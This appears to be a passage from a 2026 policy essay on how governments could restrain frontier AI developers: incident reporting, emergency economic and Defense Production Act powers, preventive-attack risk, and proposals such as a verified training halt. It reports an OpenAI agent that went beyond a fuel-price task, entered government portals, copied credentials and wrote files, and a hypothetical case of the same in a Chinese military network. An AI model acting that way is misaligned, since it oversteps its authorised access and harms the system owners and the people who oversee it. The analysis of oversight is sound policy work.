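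Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of the recommendations. The government should consider mandatory AI safety reports with fixed deadlines, covering both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It should explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses. It should consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

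That offence would close the gap over intent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But companies have had decades to work out which precautions against bribery are adequate, and a court would have much less guidance when judging precautions for an experimental AI agent.

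Prosecutors would also need evidence from inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent can use, and give them to investigators on request. Even a careful developer may not have all of this. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used Anthropic's models on those systems, citing the company's "zero data retention" policy (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

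On the same day, the government announced plans for a law, due in parliament in 2027, that would create an AI safety regulator and impose "significant penalties". Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and respond to new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly". The announcement also omitted protection for companies that report voluntarily, which a parliamentary committee had recommended in October. Without that protection, a company that discovers an intrusion before the victim does may prefer not to report it.

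### What each government could do

Australia can restrict OpenAI by setting conditions on access to its market, without proving that the United States did anything wrong. The planned duties would apply to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". If parliament words the duty on development broadly enough, it could cover even an internal model in an American data centre. A company could escape the rules by leaving the market, but its agents could still reach Australian websites. The government also has a reason not to drive developers away, because it wants them to train models in Australia, partly to gain influence over them.

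Australia's diplomatic response was mild. Albanese addressed his public complaint to Altman and told the UN General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable. Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier models. At home, Services Australia closed the portal, and the Home Affairs department ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

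The United States has more direct power over OpenAI than Australia does. Its investigators can demand records from OpenAI, and a court can punish the company for destroying them. American computer crime law also requires intentional access, so a prosecution would face much the same difficulty as in Australia. An order to stop the training runs would need a statute to authorize it, and no existing statute clearly does.

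Two general American measures came closest to addressing the problem: the White House Accord, which OpenAI signed five days after Albanese's announcement, and the Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system. If a developer reported a breach through that system, the US government would presumably decide whether to tell a foreign victim. Neither measure gives Australia a right to information, which helps explain why it wants its own reporting law.

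### If the portal had belonged to a rival's military

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI asks the agent to research fuel prices, and the agent enters a supply portal of the Chinese armed forces. It does exactly what it did in Australia, and OpenAI discovers this two months later.

China's network defenders would see commands from American computers, copied credentials and new files on a military server, which are also signs of preparation for a cyberattack. China would know that American AI companies supply the Pentagon, so the true explanation, that an AI model had gone beyond its task of finding fuel prices, would sound like a cover story. International law would not allow China to use force over copied supply records. China could take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in response to a wrong, but only against a state that was responsible for the wrong. If China mistakenly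 took them against the United States, it would itself be violating international law.

Several facts would affect how far the dispute went:

| | Escalation less likely | Escalation more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | A portal for routine statistics | A command network, above all one for nuclear forces |
| **Agent's actions** | It read files and left | It took credentials, wrote files or disrupted the system |
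| **Discovery** | The Americans give warning within days | Chinese defenders find it first |
| **Timing** | Relations are calm | The two states are in a crisis over Taiwan |
| **Pattern** | One site | Several military sites in the same weeks |
| **American response** | Officials share logs and stop the activity | Officials refuse to discuss it, or use what the agent copied |

The Australian incident would have scored badly on several of these criteria because the agent retrieved credentials and wrote files, OpenAI's agents were active on other government sites, and the company took twelve weeks to tell anyone.

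A quick warning would probably do the most to calm China, but American officials would have a strong reason not to give one. The agent would have found a hole in a rival's military network, which the NSA might want to keep open. By warning China, officials would lose an intelligence source and reveal what American models can do. But if they used the hole, they would turn a private accident into American espionage, and China would have little reason to believe their next explanation. A warning would also have to come from someone the Chinese military would take seriously, through a channel both sides had already agreed on, rather than by email to a public inbox.

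Even with the longest delay, an intrusion into a supply portal outside a crisis would most likely lead to a public accusation and perhaps a retaliatory hack of OpenAI. An agent entering a nuclear command network during a crisis would be much more dangerous, because officers might have only minutes to decide whether an attack had begun, and OpenAI would need longer than that just to find the right logs.

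## Extending these powers to AI development

In most of these cases, governments restrained firms because of something a product had done or could soon do. Some strategists think a rival state might attack the United States over an AI model that an American company is still developing. A government that took this risk seriously would need power over how companies train models and use them internally, the areas where American law gives it the least power.

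### How a private project could lead to war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope the threat of sabotage alone will discourage states from seeking sole control.

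For a private company to provoke an attack this way, four things would have to be true:

1. A lead in AI could give one state decisive power over the others.
2. A rival's leaders believe this, and think that the lead is coming soon.
3. They treat the company as an arm of its home state.
4. They decide that attacking is better than waiting.

A lead in AI could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research, because each model would help to build the next. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the leader might then disrupt its adversaries' AI projects and turn an economic advantage into military dominance, perhaps with new "wonder weapons". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are not convinced that this is possible. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would need to be confident that retaliation could not do unacceptable damage, and a few surviving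 missile submarines might be enough to inflict it.

But a rival acts on what it believes, so a mistaken belief that AI will bring decisive power could be as dangerous as a correct one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes an analysis from the research organisation RAND about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to the analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a rival has time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that advisers who convince leaders of AI's power may therefore make an attack more likely.

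It is also unclear what Chinese leaders believe. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers whether and how far China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems.

Some evidence supports the third premise. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, even though DeepMind is based in London, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A rival could take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that American companies can refuse their government. But it could also conclude from Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic that a company's independence would not last long in a crisis.

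The last premise is the weakest. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the RAND analysis, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. In the passages Clark quotes, the decision to attack depends on how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker could lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. An attack on an American data centre would do badly on the second and third, because the company could rebuild and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

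Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If an American company were ahead, the United States might therefore be the attacker. In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes argues that Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war for other reasons, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

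*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory and reaches a more pessimistic result. In its basic model, two states each choose only once, and mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back. When Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as AI misuse, conditions for cooperation can appear.

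If someone gives each of the four premises an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability of an attack is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. If a mistaken belief that AI can bring decisive power is enough to prompt an attack, the first premise is not needed and the probability doubles to about 12 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the RAND judgement suggests much lower ones. But they show that doubting whether AI can bring decisive power is not enough to dismiss the danger.

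International law would not permit such a strike. The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence, and an unfinished model does not create anything close to the urgent necessity that Webster required after the *Caroline* raid. A government that believed its survival was at stake might still attack.

### What would reassure a rival

Critics of Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a capable nation would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival, even if no one adopts this as a policy. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja assume states cannot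 trust each other with superintelligence, without asking whether a state could earn that trust.

Patell and Guest look at how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Staking the government's reputation on the promise works only if it would lose more than it could gain by breaking its word, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. A rival must also worry that a peaceful president will be succeeded by an aggressive one, or will change after gaining overwhelming power.

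They think an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would forfeit valuable assets if it broke its promise, might work better, though nobody has tried this on the necessary scale. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. But users can often get around a model's training, and a rival could not easily check what the model would do. They are more optimistic about realistic cases, where a rival is unsure whether decisive power is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in trust might then prevent an attack.

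Legal powers over companies could help the United States reassure a rival that it is slowing AI development. An executive order to slow down would not reassure the rival for long, because a president can revoke it overnight. A statute requiring court approval for the largest training runs would be harder to undo. Inspections would help more, because the rival could rely on its own observations instead of American law.

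The alternative is to make an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes increasing the resilience of the AI industry without disrupting American progress. In the RAND analysis that Clark quotes, this means dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. These would make a strike less tempting but inspection harder, because inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones. A government probably has to decide whether it cares more about resilience or ease of inspection before companies build the next generation of data centres.

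### American powers at each stage

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines which existing American laws could be used to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. Its short answer to whether these laws could support a full oversight system is "no". Most of the statutes it covers have not changed since then. The table combines its findings with the cases from 2026.

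| Stage | Federal powers | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Export licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment; perhaps allocation under the Defense Production Act | American companies can normally buy as many chips as they can afford |
| **Training** | Demands for information; deemed-export rules for foreign staff; conditions in federal contracts | No general licence, and no clear power to stop a training run |
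| **Weights** | Export licences, which officials can impose by letter | No general duty to protect weights at home; published weights are generally exempt |
| **Internal use** | Demands for information; conditions in federal contracts; criminal law after an intentional intrusion | A company needs no permission to run a model on its own computers |
| **Release** | Voluntary review; consumer protection law; exclusion from government purchases | No statute requires approval |
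| **Foreign access** | Export letters; emergency economic powers | Doubt over whether remote use is an export; an exemption for informational materials |

American law gives officials the most power over a company when it deals with someone else. They can attach conditions when it sells chips, sends model weights abroad, signs a government contract or offers a product to the public. But a company that trains a model in its own data centre with its own staff, or runs the finished model internally, may have no outside party to deal with except suppliers it has already paid. Britain's neutrality law had a similar gap until Parliament banned building warships for belligerents in 1870.

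Officials could try to stretch existing laws to cover AI development. LawAI describes two unprecedented uses of the Defense Production Act. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order those that didn't to put other work ahead of dangerous models. But officials have traditionally used the Act to increase production, and LawAI notes that the government used its priority powers for that purpose even during the coronavirus pandemic. A court might well refuse to let the government use the Act to stop production.

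Contract conditions have a firmer legal basis. Courts generally let a president impose conditions on federal contractors if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. The government could require its AI suppliers to follow safety rules during training, and even forbid them to do business with developers that don't follow those rules. LawAI thinks such a ban would be new and aggressive, but that courts would probably uphold it. A developer could still avoid these conditions by giving up government contracts and the customers who depend on them.

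The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial harm, and it has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. To restrain careless AI training, it would have to argue against each company separately that such training is an unfair practice. This authority might be useful against a developer that had already harmed consumers, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a military threat.

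Export officials can restrict what Americans do as well as what they send abroad. Under the "US persons" rules, an American needs a licence to support certain foreign weapons or military intelligence programmes, and the Commerce Department can tell a particular person by letter that their work is covered. These rules could stop an American engineer from helping a foreign army train a model, but they would not normally stop the same engineer from building a more capable one in California.

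### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act does not cover personal communications or informational materials, and it is unclear whether courts would treat model weights as informational materials.

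LawAI suggests that a president could use the Act to make AI companies pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using it to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training advanced models. Both uses involve transactions with foreigners. It is much harder to find a foreign interest for the president to regulate when an American company trains a model at home with its own chips and money.

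The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* makes a very broad reading of the Act riskier. Trump had used the Act's power to "regulate" importation to tax imports from most of the world, but the court held by six votes to three that this power does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling left the power to block foreign transactions intact, so it would not prevent a president from cutting off a foreign investor or customer. But a president who claimed that the power to "regulate" foreign property let him license domestic AI training would be departing further from the Act's wording than the reading the justices rejected.

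Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 could be more powerful, but no president has used it against computers or data centres. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. LawAI notes that most computers and data centres could arguably count as such devices. But Congress was concerned with radio signals that might guide enemy bombers, and a court would have to accept that the section also lets the president shut down much of the computer industry.

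### A threatened attack on a training run

Suppose an American company plans to start its largest training run in five weeks. A nuclear-armed rival announces that it will treat the start of the run as a threat to its survival and respond by destroying the data centre. The president wants to avoid a war, but the company does not want to delay the run.

The government could act within a day. The president would probably start by calling the company's chief executive. The company might agree to a request, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to, and few companies would want to begin a training run in a building that a foreign state had threatened to bomb. If the company refused, the Commerce Department could send a letter barring its foreign engineers from the project, but its American engineers could continue without them.

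The president could also declare a national emergency. The rival's threat would easily meet the requirement that the danger come from abroad, and he could then block foreign money or customers connected with the project. His power to prohibit the training run would be unclear, because the run would be a domestic activity. Another part of section 606 lets the president close wire communication facilities when he proclaims a threat of war. This might let him cut the data centre's network connections, but the chips inside could keep running.

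A company directly ordered to stop training an AI model would probably challenge the order in court within days, citing the steel seizure case. The government's argument would be stronger than Truman's in one respect, because Congress had rejected emergency seizures in labour disputes but has not clearly rejected a power to pause AI training. A judge might therefore place the order in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight".

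The president would have a stronger legal case for a pause if he had agreed on it with the rival country. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Presidents have no similar history of settling disputes by stopping a domestic business, so the precedent would help the government but not guarantee a win.

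The president would have much firmer authority over the armed forces. He could move air defences to the site, tell the rival what retaliation to expect and open talks, all without restraining the company.

Within a month, the government could use the Defense Production Act to demand information about the training run. If the Act's compulsory powers were in force, officials could also place priority orders for computing power, which would force the company to do government work on its chips before continuing the run. An order for work the military needed would be lawful, but the company would have a good case against one that was obviously a pretext for keeping the chips busy.

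Section 708 might be the most useful part of the Act. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use it to agree on a temporary pause so that the company under threat would not lose ground to its American competitors, though the agreement would not bind foreign developers.

A month is very little time for officials starting from nothing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular interviews with developers' employees, resident inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills, and plans with agreed triggers. An inspector who already knew the project could tell the president whether the rival's fears made sense. Without one, the president would have to rely on the company, which wants to go ahead, and on intelligence about what the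 rival believes.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that placed participants in a similar crisis. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected an advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Orders from the officials who most want to act quickly may therefore be the least likely to survive in court.

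Congress could pass a law giving the president a clear power to pause a training run, subject to a time limit, court review and compensation. It can act quickly in an emergency, as it did in 2001 when it passed the authorisation to use force three days after the attacks of 11 September. But a law written in three days would probably be too broad, which is a good reason to draft one before anyone makes a threat.

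The president might still be wise to let the training go ahead. If he stops it, the rival learns that threats work and may object to the next data centre too. Patell and Guest partly answer the complaint that reassurance is a concession by arguing that the United States benefits if it avoids a war with a near-equal power. Their argument is more convincing when both sides give something up. An American pause in return for inspections of the rival's projects would be easier to defend than a unilateral one.

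### Proposals for new law

The main proposals differ over what triggers government action, who decides, and what a company can do about a mistake.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Congress bars release unless the developer joins an Energy Department testing programme | Ordinary lawsuits |
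| **Anthropic's draft bill** | A model that the Commerce Department wants to stop | A court, on the department's application | A judge examines the case before making an order |
| **State ownership** | A decision by Congress to take over development | Officials running the project | Claims for compensation |
| **Internationally verified halt** | Training above an agreed amount of computing | The participating states | Inspection by other states |

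Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in the bill's testing program. It targets release, so by itself it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. In 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney had suggested a possible licensing scheme for models above a computing threshold.

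Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before acting. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 took effect within hours and contained no reasons, whereas an application to a court would have to include some. Going to court would be slower, although judges can issue temporary orders within a day and review classified evidence in private. The bigger difficulty is judges' limited expertise. The judges in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic doubted that they could second-guess the government about how a model might behave, and a court that always defers to officials would add little protection.

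A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply before training begins, an advantage over a test of what the finished model can do, but it becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the lowest rate, or fewer than 1,700 after one year at the highest. A threshold fixed by statute could miss dangerous models before Congress changed it.

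California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a stage at which federal law requires almost no disclosure. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law creates a general power to stop a training run.

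The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ operations in training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, fine developers, and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. But the Act exempts military uses and most research done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could keep an American model out of Europe but could not stop the company from finishing it in the United States.

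**State ownership.** The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also have the Energy Department propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A government that owned the leading developer could decide directly what the company trained, without needing a transaction to regulate. Congress could authorise nationalisation, but compensating the owners would cost far more than it did in the nuclear industry in 1946.

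Nationalisation would make the preventive-war problem worse in one respect, because a rival would know for certain that the developer was an arm of the state. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a single state-led project partly because rivals could easily notice it and would have a strong motive to sabotage it. Supporters can answer that a government can protect a data centre and negotiate over it better than a private company can. Both points seem right, so state ownership makes more sense as part of an agreement with rivals than as a way to win a race against them.

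Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a verified halt, an agreement under which states would prohibit training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Each state would let the others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

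He wants the limit to apply to training because training is much easier to restrain than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once other states know that a dangerous model exists, its owner also cannot prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive.

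Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold, because a state could secretly continue development. Barnett accepts that verification is difficult but thinks governments still have a chance, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and very few factories make the best chips. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the economic benefits of their existing models.

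### Objections to stronger powers

Officials could use a power over AI development to punish companies they dislike. This objection is serious because a federal judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The danger would remain without a new law, since officials used existing procurement and export laws against the company and relied on informal requests elsewhere. A narrow statute could make abuse harder if it set out the test officials must apply, required written reasons, limited how long an order lasts and gave the company a prompt hearing. It would help little if it left the old powers untouched, because officials could choose whichever power had the fewest safeguards.

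American restraint could also give China the lead. Barnett agrees that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. A short pause, by contrast, might set the United States back a few months, which could be worth accepting to avoid a war or fix a dangerous model, especially if China is further behind than that. Nobody can be sure how large the American lead is, so a president would be taking a risk whether or not they ordered a pause.

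Companies and researchers might move abroad. Individual researchers could do so fairly easily, and Barnett warns that they might choose countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. A frontier developer would find it harder because it needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. It would also need American permission to take advanced chips to many countries, and US officials could send it a letter requiring a licence to export its model weights. A company's threat to leave is probably strongest before it builds its largest data centres.

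The objection about secret state projects is the hardest to answer. A government could stop its private companies and continue the same work in a classified laboratory, or a rival state could do the work secretly while American firms obeyed the rules. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and that even an honest state would struggle to prove it had no secret programme. He thinks it would help that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, because others might notice if a government recruited many of the best ones. In 1942 a Russian physicist similarly inferred that America had a secret programme when American articles on fission stopped appearing. But this way of detecting secret projects would fail if AI systems learned to do most of the research.
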